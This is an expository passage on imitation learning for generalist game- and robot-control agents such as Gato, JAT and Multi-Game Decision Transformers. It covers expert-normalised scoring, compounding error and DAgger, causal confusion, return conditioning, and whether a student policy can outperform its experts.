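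Gallouédec and colleagues tested the final network for 100 episodes on each of its 157 control tasks. They set the 100% mark at the expert's average in the training data, not at its best stretch. Their main figure is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the middle half. It came to 65.8% overall. The choice of average matters a great deal, as their two sets of figures show:

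| Domain | JAT's tasks | JAT, interquartile mean | JAT, plain mean | Gato, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 14.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% on 51 games |
| BabyAI | 39 | 99.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% on 46 levels |
| MuJoCo | 11 | 84.8% | 73.6% | not tested |
| Meta-World | 50 | 65.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% on 45 tasks |

On Atari, a few games pull the plain mean up. JAT scored above 80% on Krull, Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong and Freeway, and 1% or less on eleven games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, so dropping the top quarter of scores removes most of the successes. On BabyAI, JAT did poorly on only a minority of levels, so dropping the bottom quarter removes most of the failures and leaves a nearly perfect score. Both averages are valid, but the 99.0% alone doesn't show that JAT scored about 50% on BossLevel.

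Gallouédec and colleagues compare JAT with Gato and warn that readers should interpret the comparison "with great caution". They had to estimate the random scores for Gato's tasks, and they normalised by their own experts, which were not Gato's. On MuJoCo there is nothing to compare directly, so they cite Gato's 63.6% on the DM Control Suite as a rough reference. Even so, they describe JAT as outperforming Gato on Atari, by 31.1% to 30.9%. A lead of 0.2 points between two agents with different experts and different sets of games means nothing. It may not even exist, because the per-game scores in their appendix average about 25% over the 55 games that have one, and they don't explain the difference. (Their MuJoCo and BabyAI means do agree with the appendix to within a point.)

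Human-normalised scores are a better way to compare the two agents on Atari because they don't depend on the experts. JAT beat the average human on 21 of 57 games, and Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51. That puts Gato somewhat ahead, although JAT was much smaller and had far less training. On Meta-World, Gato's 24-point lead is probably too large for differences in normalisation to explain, though Gato also had the advantage of access to the simulator's internal state.

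To measure how much JAT gains from predicting observations as well as actions, Gallouédec and colleagues trained the network with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the observation error counts. With $\kappa = 0$, which is ordinary behaviour cloning, the score was 94.5%. With $\kappa = 0.005$ it was 99.1%, and the margins of error (1.1 and 0.4 points) are small enough for the difference to be real. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the extra objective got in the way and the score fell. The experiment used only six tasks, Pong and Freeway among them, and a student could get within six points of its experts on those without any help. It shows that predicting observations can close the last part of a gap. It doesn't show what the method would do for a game like Breakout, where JAT scored 8.8 points against its expert's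 703.

JAT learned little or nothing on some tasks. On Meta-World it did no better than random at basketball or at picking an object out of a hole, and barely better at sweeping or at pressing a handle from the side, although its experts could do all four. It scored 2% on a BabyAI level that involves moving two objects across a room, and 10% on MuJoCo's humanoid, the most complicated walking body. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't always identify which Meta-World task it was given.

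### When the expert is weak

An expert-normalised score measures a student's performance relative to its expert's. A student can score highly and still perform poorly if its expert was poor, as some of JAT's were.

Gallouédec and colleagues note that their expert on the Atari game Asterix averaged 3,699.6 points, while R2D2, a stronger reinforcement-learning agent, had reached 999,153.3. JAT scored 800, or 17% of the way from random play to its expert. A student that copied the expert perfectly would score 100% on that scale, but about 0.35% on a scale from random play to R2D2's score.

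The high scores in their appendix need the same scrutiny. JAT's best result on Atari is 98% on Pitfall, an adventure game where players lose points for accidents and gain thousands for treasure. The expert averaged −1.4, so it had learned to avoid accidents but evidently never collected any treasure. JAT averaged −6.7 and the random policy −229.4, so JAT matched the expert closely by learning to lose very few points. On Meta-World's assembly task, JAT scored 96% of the level of an expert that, according to the researchers, had itself failed to reach the expected performance.

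If the expert is no better than random, the scale stops working altogether:

- On Bowling, the expert averaged 20.4 and the random policy 23.1, so the denominator is negative. JAT averaged 22.4, which beats the expert and loses to chance.
- On Venture, all three scored zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.
- On the Meta-World task called disassemble, the expert was 2.5 points above random, less than its own variation from episode to episode. JAT's score there is 17%, with a standard deviation of 391 points.

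The researchers leave the first two out as undefined, but the third has a score like any other.

Gato's results may have the same problem. Its average on the 28 further Atari games is 57.8%, nearly twice its average on the standard 51. Gato may have copied those experts better, or the experts may have been weaker and easier to match, and there is no way to tell which without the raw returns.

A reference can also be too strong. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that a student may not be able to match the BabyAI bot's score, because the bot has extra information.

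The simplest remedy is to print the experts' raw results next to the percentages. *Segment to Focus* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recordings containing visual distractions, does this so that readers can judge whether a gap reflects a hard task or an unattainable target. On one of its Meta-World tasks, inserting a peg into a hole from the side, the expert succeeded only 77.2% of the time, so a student with a perfect normalised score would still fail nearly one attempt in four.

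The meaning of "expert" varies between papers. *ANO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method, also reports expert-normalised scores on MuJoCo, but its expert is TD3, a familiar competing algorithm from 2018 that supplied no recordings. A score of 100% in that paper means that the method performed as well as TD3, and does not measure imitation.

### Scores since 2024

Gato has had no published successor with the same range of tasks. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described it as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. More recent work on such agents tends to start from JAT, because its experts and weights are public.

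In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 300 million weights on 87 simulated control tasks. They took most of their Meta-World and MuJoCo experts from JAT's release, but trained replacements for some Meta-World experts they found unsatisfactory. They report that Vintix generally came close to its experts on the training tasks, and that it beat JAT by a significant margin on both Meta-World and MuJoCo, measured as a share of the expert's level.

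Polubarov and colleagues measured Vintix against the improved experts and took JAT's scores from its own paper, where the experts were weaker, so Vintix faced a higher standard. But Vintix, unlike JAT, could play many practice episodes of a task and adjust to the rewards it received before the researchers scored it. They used the number of practice episodes that gave the best result on each task. Vintix also learned from recordings that progress from random to expert play, a method that belongs with copying whole training histories. Its result therefore suggests that a student can get closer to its experts than JAT did on these two domains, but not that plain behaviour cloning can. Vintix's successor, *Vintix II* (2026), covers ten domains, but its full comparison with the first version uses a separate test set, so that comparison doesn't measure how well the network copied its training tasks.

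Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the newest Atari score for JAT in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested it on all 57 games as a baseline for their own method, and its human-normalised score was 0.97, about the level of the average human. Their method adds a small module that adjusts JAT's choices after each episode according to the result. This raised the score to 1.07, with gains on 47 of the 57 games.

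Most of the large apparent improvement over the 37.6% of human level that Gallouédec and colleagues reported for the same agent in 2024 probably comes from using a different kind of average. The 2024 figure is an interquartile mean, while the one from Zang and colleagues appears to be a plain mean, which a handful of games with scores several times the human level can raise substantially. The tests also differed, because Zang and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the agent lost a life. They describe the base model as trained on 50 episodes per game, so it may not be exactly the network that Gallouédec and colleagues released. We can't tell from these two figures whether JAT got any closer to its experts, and Zang and colleagues don't report an expert-normalised score.

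## Why does a copied policy fall short of its expert?

A student can predict its expert's moves almost perfectly on recordings and still play badly. During training, every observation comes from an episode the expert played. When the student plays, its own earlier moves determine what it observes next, which may be unlike anything in the recordings.

### Small mistakes that grow

Suppose a Pong expert always keeps its paddle level with the ball. A student that moves the wrong way once ends up far from the ball, where the expert never was. Its next move is close to a guess and may take it further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors compound, and that the loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

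Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the student's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Let an episode have $T$ steps, each worth at most one point of reward. If $J$ is the average return, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\pi_{\text{student}}) \le T^2 \epsilon .$$

The chance that an episode contains any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, and an episode with a mistake can lose at most all $T$ points. With an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ steps, at most one episode in ten contains a mistake, so the average loss is at most 10 points out of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 points out of 1,000, which guarantees nothing. Gato's Atari episodes average about 900 decisions, so the bound guarantees almost nothing there, even for a student that copies 99.9% of moves correctly.

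The worst case, in which one mistake leads to many more, can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The formula for its expected mistakes matches a two-valued sequence where one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. If mistakes didn't spread, it would give about one over 1,000 steps.

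Mistakes matter less in most games, but Ross and colleagues found the same kind of failure in Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because no recording showed how to get out of that position. More recordings of the expert didn't help, since the expert never got stuck.

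### Having the expert label the student's states

Their remedy, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), first trains the student on the expert's recordings, as usual. The student then plays, and the expert labels every state the student reaches with the action the expert would take there. The researchers add these examples to the data, retrain the student on everything and repeat the process. The data now includes Mario standing against an obstacle, along with what the expert would do to get past it.

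In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, a driver trained by ordinary behavioral cloning kept falling off, however much data it was trained on. A driver trained with 15 rounds of DAgger never fell off.

DAgger also has a better bound. Let $u$ be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The student then falls short of the expert by at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the student itself reaches. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of at most 5 points, then a student with an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps loses at most about 5 points plus the constant. In Pong, a player who misses the ball loses a point and play restarts, so $u$ is small. If one mistake ruins the episode, as when a robot drops a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the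 advantage disappears.

If a policy queries its expert during training, the expert must remain available throughout, which takes a lot of computation when there are many experts. *AdaDexTrack* (Adalibieke, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined a large set of reinforcement-learned specialists into one policy for a robot hand, and used behaviour cloning to avoid querying them all over several rounds. Errors accumulated over long movements, so the paper added a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, to correct the first, whereas Gato has no such network.

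### When length does not matter

The quadratic bound is pessimistic because it assumes that mistakes are spread across episodes. An error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps gives 100 mistakes. If each falls in a different episode, they can spoil 100 episodes and lower the average score by 10 points. If they all fall in one episode, the average drops by at most 0.1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore bound the number of spoiled episodes directly. Until their first disagreement, the student and a deterministic expert produce the same play. The chance that the student departs from the expert at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, and the recordings measure it with the expert playing. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss that Gato uses, reduces this chance in proportion to the number of recorded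 episodes $n$, however long they are. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\pi_{\text{student}}) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest return an episode can have and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the student could represent. The episode length doesn't appear. If every step is worth up to one point, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of its square.

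The proof requires the expert to be deterministic and to be a policy the student can represent. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the main part of the loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. The horizon-free result also depends on the student using the same weights at every step, as transformers do. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that queries the expert as DAgger does, can improve on cloning for every class of policies. They also construct cases where querying helps enormously.

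Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes didn't significantly increase the student's loss on a simulated walker or the Atari game Beam Rider. They gave the student the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences did make the student worse. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

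Gato probably violates the theorem's main condition, because it has to fit hundreds of experts into one network and some of them used information that Gato doesn't receive. If even the best available student makes mistakes at some fixed rate, the factor of $T$ can return. Gato's experts were not fixed either, since the recordings mix successive versions of the same agent. The bound is also far too loose to use directly. If every possible setting of 1.18 billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, then with 63 million episodes the bound still allows a loss of more than 1,600 times the maximum return. The theorem shows that long episodes need not hurt a cloned policy, but it gives no guarantee for Gato.

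Robots pose a further problem because a student's torque never matches the expert's exactly, so every episode contains small disagreements. Their effect depends on whether the physical system dampens or amplifies them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses cases where the student's deviation while acting is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. The walker experiment suggests that the gap isn't always this large in continuous control.

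Recent work on robots has tried to measure how much compounding error matters in practice. Many robot policies predict several actions at once and carry them all out before using a new observation, and they often perform better this way. A common explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to build up. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this with interventions that reduce compounding error, including a form of DAgger. Compounding error played a significant role in the advantage only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations, and its effect was harder to detect when the expert's actions depended on more than the current state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also rejects the idea that fewer decisions are the cause, because policies that made a new decision at every step, but from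 an old observation, did about as well. According to its theory, however, both methods reduce compounding error.

### Copying the wrong cause

A student can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A student that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose the expert brakes for 100 frames each time a pedestrian crosses. The light predicts the expert's action in 99 of those frames, and only the first requires noticing the pedestrian. A student that relies on the light therefore has a low average loss, but on the road it never starts to brake.

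Such a clue is present whenever the student can see its previous action. De Haan and colleagues tested this in three Atari games by printing the previous action as a number in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the student shown the number predicted held-out expert moves better than the student without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite experiments by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game, where a student that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better but covered only 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for a student without them. It also collided about twice as often, but the collision counts varied widely.

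Gato's input includes its own past actions as far back as its context reaches, so it has the same opportunity to copy them. The real stacking robot is probably an exception, because the shortened context there would have removed those past actions.

More expert data alone may not fix the problem if the misleading clue remains reliable in that data. DAgger helps because the student's own play breaks the link between the clue and the right action. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about a few states or by comparing the returns the network earns with different subsets. Their method needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger.

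Causal confusion still occurs in transformer policies. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a transformer that learns which observations to use and that outperformed a standard transformer policy. When the researchers gave it all the observations, it succeeded in 2% of attempts. They suspect irrelevant inputs were partly responsible, but the network had also had little training with the full set, so the 2% doesn't measure the effect of causal confusion alone.

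### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

When several tasks look alike, the student's own actions can mislead it about which task it faces. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A student trained on recordings of this expert learns that each box is right half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

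Now let the model choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, with a 50% chance of finding the prize. But its prediction, once it has picked, is a prize with probability 1, because in the recordings an opened box always had one. The error lies in how the model updates its probabilities for the hidden fact $\theta$ (here, the location of the prize) after an action $a$ and an observation $o$:

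$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The update should include the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ when the expert chose the action, because the expert knew $\theta$. When the model chose it, the action carries no information about $\theta$, so the update should leave that factor out. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating the action as an *intervention*, a change made from outside the process that generated the data.

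Gato's own actions could mislead it about which task to do. Suppose it controls the Meta-World faucet without a prompt, and opening and closing are equally likely tasks. It samples a first movement that the closing expert makes 90% of the time and the opening expert 10%. Once that movement enters its input, the probability of the closing task rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although nothing in the environment has indicated which task is wanted. A second such movement raises it to about 0.99. Gato may then competently close the faucet when it should have opened it.

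A demonstration is meant to identify the task before Gato acts. If a recording of the faucet being opened makes that task 0.999 probable, the same misleading first movement lowers the probability only to about 0.991. Reed and colleagues say the prompt "screens off" the hidden variable in this way. Gallouédec and colleagues' agent had no such prompt, which may partly explain why it failed some Meta-World tasks.

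It isn't clear how much the prompt helps, because Reed and colleagues used it by default in all the control results they presented. In their early experiments, different ways of building the prompt gave very similar results, which they attribute to the short context. They mention a second remedy, online training with immediate feedback from the expert, but didn't try it.

### What the recordings leave out

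Gato's loss doesn't use rewards, so it treats all wrong moves alike. A wrong move in Pong counts the same whether the ball is at the far end or about to pass the paddle. Foster and colleagues construct a task that a student can learn in a handful of episodes if the expert also shows how much worse each alternative action is, but that could otherwise take arbitrarily many. The student has to play and get this feedback on the states it reaches, because adding the same information to finished recordings doesn't help in their example.

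A copied policy can also fall short because the expert had information that the student lacks. Suppose the BabyAI bot has to fetch a key and knows which of two doors it is behind. A student that can't see the key can at best learn to choose each door as often as the bot did, however many recordings it trains on. The bot also never opens the wrong door, so the student has no example of finding an empty room and turning back. Gato's high average on BabyAI suggests that this wasn't a serious handicap on most levels.

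Memory can play the same role as private information. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in a household-robot competition, gives the example of a robot holding a radio. The scene looks the same at the start and end of the task, so a policy that acts only on the current image has no basis for choosing whether to begin or stop.

Recordings of successful episodes also contain few recoveries from serious errors. The competition's training data consisted only of successes, and Gato's filter removed episodes with low returns. Selecting data this way keeps the student from copying failures, but it also removes many of the situations the student will reach through its own mistakes. Because Gato's experts were still learning, some successful episodes probably include small slips and corrections. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a study of robot policies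 that take images and language as input, notes that such policies often can't recover on their own once they drift from their training data. Researchers have responded by collecting recovery data or adding a separate mechanism that returns the robot to familiar states.

*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports results for a vision-language model that directs a simulated agent through household tasks. After supervised training, the model completed 24.1% of tasks with at most ten subtasks and 13.8% of longer ones. Further training, in which it acted and learned to recover from errors, raised these rates to 38.9% and 29.4%. Its success rate on long tasks rose from 57% to 76% of its rate on short tasks, as one would expect if recovery matters more in longer episodes. The further training also used feedback on whether the model's actions worked, so the gain can't be credited to recovery practice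 alone.

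## Can a student outperform the policies it learned from?

A student can fairly easily outperform the average of the recordings it learned from. Those recordings often cover an expert's whole training, including its unskilled early play, so their average performance is below the expert's final performance. Outperforming the fully trained expert is much harder, and a claim that a student is "better than its data" usually means that it beat the average.

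Plain behaviour cloning doesn't reliably produce a student that outperforms the policies it learned from. If half the recordings come from a weak version of an expert and half from a strong one, a student that imitates them perfectly will play like a mixture of the two. To do better, it needs a way to favour the good behaviour. Most methods use the recorded rewards to identify that behaviour, but one works without them.

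### One network, 41 games and every stage of training

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single network of 200 million weights on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. They used two training runs per game, 50 successive versions of the agent per run and a million steps per version, which makes 4.1 billion steps. Unlike Reed and colleagues, they kept the weak episodes. Their reasoning was that poor play is more varied than good play and shows the consequences of bad decisions, and that there is no natural line between expert and non-expert play. (They also set aside five other games to test transfer.)

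The network uses *return conditioning*, the Decision Transformer's method of predicting actions from future return, to learn from weak play without imitating it. Setting a high target return at test time should then produce the moves that went with high returns in the training data.

In the original version, a person chooses the starting target return and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent receives it. Choosing good starting targets by hand for 41 games would take a lot of knowledge about each one, so Lee and colleagues had the network predict the returns.

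This required changing the order of the tokens. The original Decision Transformer puts the return before the observation. Lee and colleagues put the 36 image patches first, followed by the return, the action and the reward, so that the network can learn to predict the return from the screen. Each timestep takes 39 tokens, and the network can take in four timesteps, or 156 tokens. It outputs a probability for each whole-number return from −20 to 100. Rewards count only as −1, 0 or 1, so a return of 100 means roughly a hundred more scoring events, whatever each is worth in the game.

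### How the network aims for expert play

The network's prediction describes all the recordings, good and bad. To get expert play, Lee and colleagues tilt it towards high returns. They sample a target return $R$ with probability proportional to

$$P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

where $P(R)$ is the network's prediction, $R_{\text{low}} = -20$, $R_{\text{high}} = 100$ and $\kappa = 10$. Suppose the network considers only three returns possible:

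| Return | Predicted probability | Exponential factor | Product | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.45 | 341 | 154 | 12.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 22,026 | 1,101 | 87.6% |

The best outcome goes from a 5% chance to about 88%. The program samples a target from the new probabilities, and the network predicts an action to go with it. It does this again at every step, using the new screen, instead of counting down from one fixed number. (The example leaves out one detail, which is that Lee and colleagues also drop the lowest-scoring options before sampling.)

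The exponential factor stands for the probability that play with return $R$ is expert play. Its shape and the value of $\kappa$ are assumptions. Training doesn't use the factor, so changing it doesn't require retraining the network. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 128 returns from the network and keeping the highest, which worked about as well.

### Results on the training games

The interquartile mean of the network's human-normalised scores was 126%, compared with 101% for the recordings. Lee and colleagues also trained the same transformer by behaviour cloning, without the return tokens. By their count, the return-conditioned network beat this clone in 31 of the 41 games. Its raw score was higher in 35 games in their table, so they may not have counted some narrow leads, such as 101.5 to 101.0 on Amidar. Other leads were large, such as 5,174 to 1,176 on Seaquest.

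Lee and colleagues trained smaller networks, with 40 million weights, on only the best 10% of episodes from each game. Selecting episodes this way improved behaviour cloning but made return conditioning worse. Return conditioning on the full data also beat cloning on the selected data. This fits the idea that cloning trains a network to imitate every recorded move, while return conditioning lets it learn that a bad move leads to a bad result.

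Performance rose with size across networks of 10, 40 and 200 million weights, and size seems to have determined whether the student outperformed its training data. The 40-million-weight network averaged 95% over five training runs, below the 101% scored in the recordings it learned from.

Lee and colleagues also trained a variant of DQN to learn all the games at once by playing them, for about four billion steps. It came second among the generalists, with a median score of 68% of human level. They suggest that such an agent has to explore each game as well as learn from it, while the student only has to learn what specialists have already found. Specialists trained on a single game did better than any of the generalists.

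### Better than which expert?

The 101% appears to be an average over the DQNs' whole training, including early versions, so a student can beat it without beating the DQNs at their best. Lee and colleagues tested separately whether the student could beat their best, by comparing its three best episodes in each game with the best score in the recordings. They found a significant improvement in a number of games.

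That metric shows how well the student can play at its best. With only 16 episodes per game, a student that usually failed and occasionally excelled could look as good as one that played well throughout. Luck also helped set the best recorded score, which came from one exceptional episode out of a great many. A cleaner test would compare the average scores of the student and the fully trained DQN over many episodes each, but the published results don't include one.

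The headline score also comes from a single training run. Over the five runs of the 40-million-weight network, the interquartile mean had a standard deviation of five points. If the large network varies by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain a 25-point lead.

### Choosing the target return

The tilting rule is the same for all games, but 100 scoring events may be routine in one game and impossible in another. Suppose the network in the example above mistakenly gave a return of 100 a probability of 0.1%, and a return of 50 a probability of 49.9%. After tilting, 100 would still come up about 11% of the time. At those steps, the network would have to choose an action for a return it never encountered in that game.

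Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found this kind of problem in practice. In the two games whose distributions they plot, the original rule could select targets between 60 and 100, although no recorded episode had returned that much. They kept the published network and changed only how it gets its targets. They defined expert play as the last 10% of a DQN's episodes. For each game, they then replaced the exponential factor with the share of recorded episodes at each return that were expert play. They also corrected the network's predicted returns towards the recorded ones when the two disagreed.

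On 39 of the games, the interquartile mean rose from 135% to 173% of human level. The new factor alone gave 161%, and the correction alone gave 137%. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. On Krull the average rose from about human level to more than six times that, while on Frostbite it fell from 50% to 19%. Video Pinball stayed far below random play under every rule, so the network evidently never learned that game well enough for a better target to help. All the results come from one trained network, but its weights didn't change, so differences in training can't explain the gain.

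Other recent work treats choosing the target return as a practical problem. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a known target can give optimal results, but that an unknown one adds considerably to the tuning. If tuning means trying out different targets in the environment, it also gives up part of the advantage of learning from recordings. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), which applies the method to sending notifications, the model predicts the distribution of future returns at each step, and the operator chooses a quantile of it, such as the 90th percentile, instead of guessing a target.

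A good target return is useful only if the network's behaviour follows it. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return, and proposes using $Q$-values to align behaviour with the target.

### When a high target backfires

Even a perfectly trained network with unlimited data can go wrong under return conditioning, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They start from what the network learns in that ideal case:

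$$\pi(a \mid s, R) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a).$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P(R \mid s, a)$ is how often a return of $R$ followed. So the student favours actions that have produced a return of exactly $R$, which may not be the actions with the highest average return.

One of their examples is a choice between a safe option that always returns 0.9 and a gamble that returns 1 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise 0. (The numbers are for illustration.) With a target of 1, the student always gambles, because only the gamble has ever returned 1, and so it averages 0.1. A target of 0.9 would fix this. In another example, option A returns 1 with a probability of 0.9 and option B returns 1 with a probability of 0.1, but the recorded agent chose A only 10% of the time. With a target of 1, the student weights A by $0.1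 \times 0.9$ and B by $0.9 \times 0.1$. The weights are equal, so it picks each option half the time and averages 0.5. This is a clear improvement on the recorded agent's average of 0.18, but always choosing A would average 0.9. No other target helps, because the only other return is 0.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a high target favours actions with a high upper tail of returns rather than a high average return.

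Chance is the source of the trouble in both examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to its target if three conditions hold: the environment is nearly deterministic, the recordings contain the target return often enough, and the program lowers the target by each reward received. The average shortfall from the target is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

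where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded episodes that reach the target and $H$ is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, the student falls at most 1.2 points short, out of a possible 10. With $\epsilon = 0$ it doesn't fall short at all.

Atari suits the method well in this respect. Lee and colleagues also switched off "sticky actions", a setting that sometimes repeats the previous move at random, so the same moves should lead to much the same results each time. The theorem doesn't cover their network exactly, though, because the network samples a new target at each step instead of lowering the old one.

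Even in a deterministic environment, a student may not outperform the policies it learned from if good episodes are too rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which a poor route leads to ordinary returns more often than the good route does, because the recorded agent rarely made the right moves on the good route. Only a return higher than the poor route can produce shows which route is better. For a task of $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed to find such a return grows as $10^{H/2}$, which is ten billion for 20 steps.

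Return conditioning also can't generally combine the good parts of different episodes, an ability researchers call *stitching*. Suppose the recordings from starting point A show the agent either collecting a nearby prize worth 0.5 or walking to a junction, turning left and getting nothing. In another recording, which started from B, the agent reached the same junction, turned right and got 1. The best plan from A is to go to the junction and turn right. But no episode from A returned more than 0.5, so a student that starts there with the highest return recorded from A as its target will go for the nearby prize.

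On most of the standard benchmark datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, methods that learn values did better than return conditioning, and the gap was largest on mazes that require stitching. Return conditioning did better on a task with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, which were good but not optimal and covered few situations.

### Keeping only the good episodes

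A simpler way to use rewards is to filter the recordings and then clone what remains, as Reed and colleagues did for Gato. In the earlier ten-episode example of Gato's filter, the four episodes it keeps average 19.25, compared with 11.8 for all ten. A student that reproduced those four would score well above the average of the recordings, but only about as well as the expert did in its best stretch. If luck contributed to those scores, even a perfect copy would do worse, because it wouldn't have the same luck.

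Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive essentially the same theoretical guarantees for filtering as for return conditioning. The main difference is that filtering throws away most of the data, while return conditioning can learn something from it. Return conditioning is also a harder learning problem, since the policy has to learn how to act for every possible return.

Whether the Decision Transformer outperforms filtered cloning depends on the task. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two on simulated robot tasks. When rewards were sparse, a small ordinary network trained by filtered cloning did as well as the Decision Transformer or better. Lee and colleagues had found that the Decision Transformer did better on Atari. Sparse rewards may explain part of the difference. If a task records only success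 or failure, filtering keeps nearly all the information in the return, whereas an Atari score distinguishes many levels of play.

The transformer may also matter less on single tasks than on many at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a small network with return conditioning matched the Decision Transformer on most datasets in a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues found that, on 41 games at once, transformers clearly outperformed convolutional networks (a common design for images) trained with the same kind of return conditioning.

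### Averaging out an expert's mistakes

A student can outperform its expert without reward information if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose an expert chooses the best of four moves 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. A student that learned these probabilities exactly and sampled its moves from them would play no better than the expert. But if it always chose the most probable move, it would always play the best one.

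Choosing the most probable move can also combine experts with different strengths. Suppose one expert always finds the best of four moves in half of all positions, another does so in the other half, and each guesses in the rest. Each expert is right 62.5% of the time. A student trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 62.5% in every position, and each of the others 12.5%. If the student samples from these probabilities, it only matches the experts, but if it always chooses the most probable move, it is right every time.

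Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, in a simplified setting, a student that samples from what it learned can't beat the best of its experts, while one that favours the most probable choices sometimes can. They tested this with transformers of 50 million weights that learned chess from transcripts of human games on the website Lichess. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. When the networks almost always chose their most probable continuation, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not exceed the rating of the players it learned from.

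Most of the gain came from a few positions. Using the chess program Stockfish, Zhang and colleagues estimated that picking the most probable moves raised the winning chances of the network trained on the weakest players by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. The researchers suggest that the third network failed because stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves less to average out. Their measurements of how much the recorded moves vary support this.

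The networks received no ratings or rewards. Each game's record includes the result, but only after the moves, so the networks can't use it to predict them.

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say that it gives no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's. Their students learned from people, but reinforcement-learned experts also make random mistakes, such as a DQN's exploratory moves. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all the experts share, however. Every DQN that Parisotto and colleagues trained on Krull learned the same odd routine, so a student's most probable moves would follow that routine.

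### Learning values from recordings

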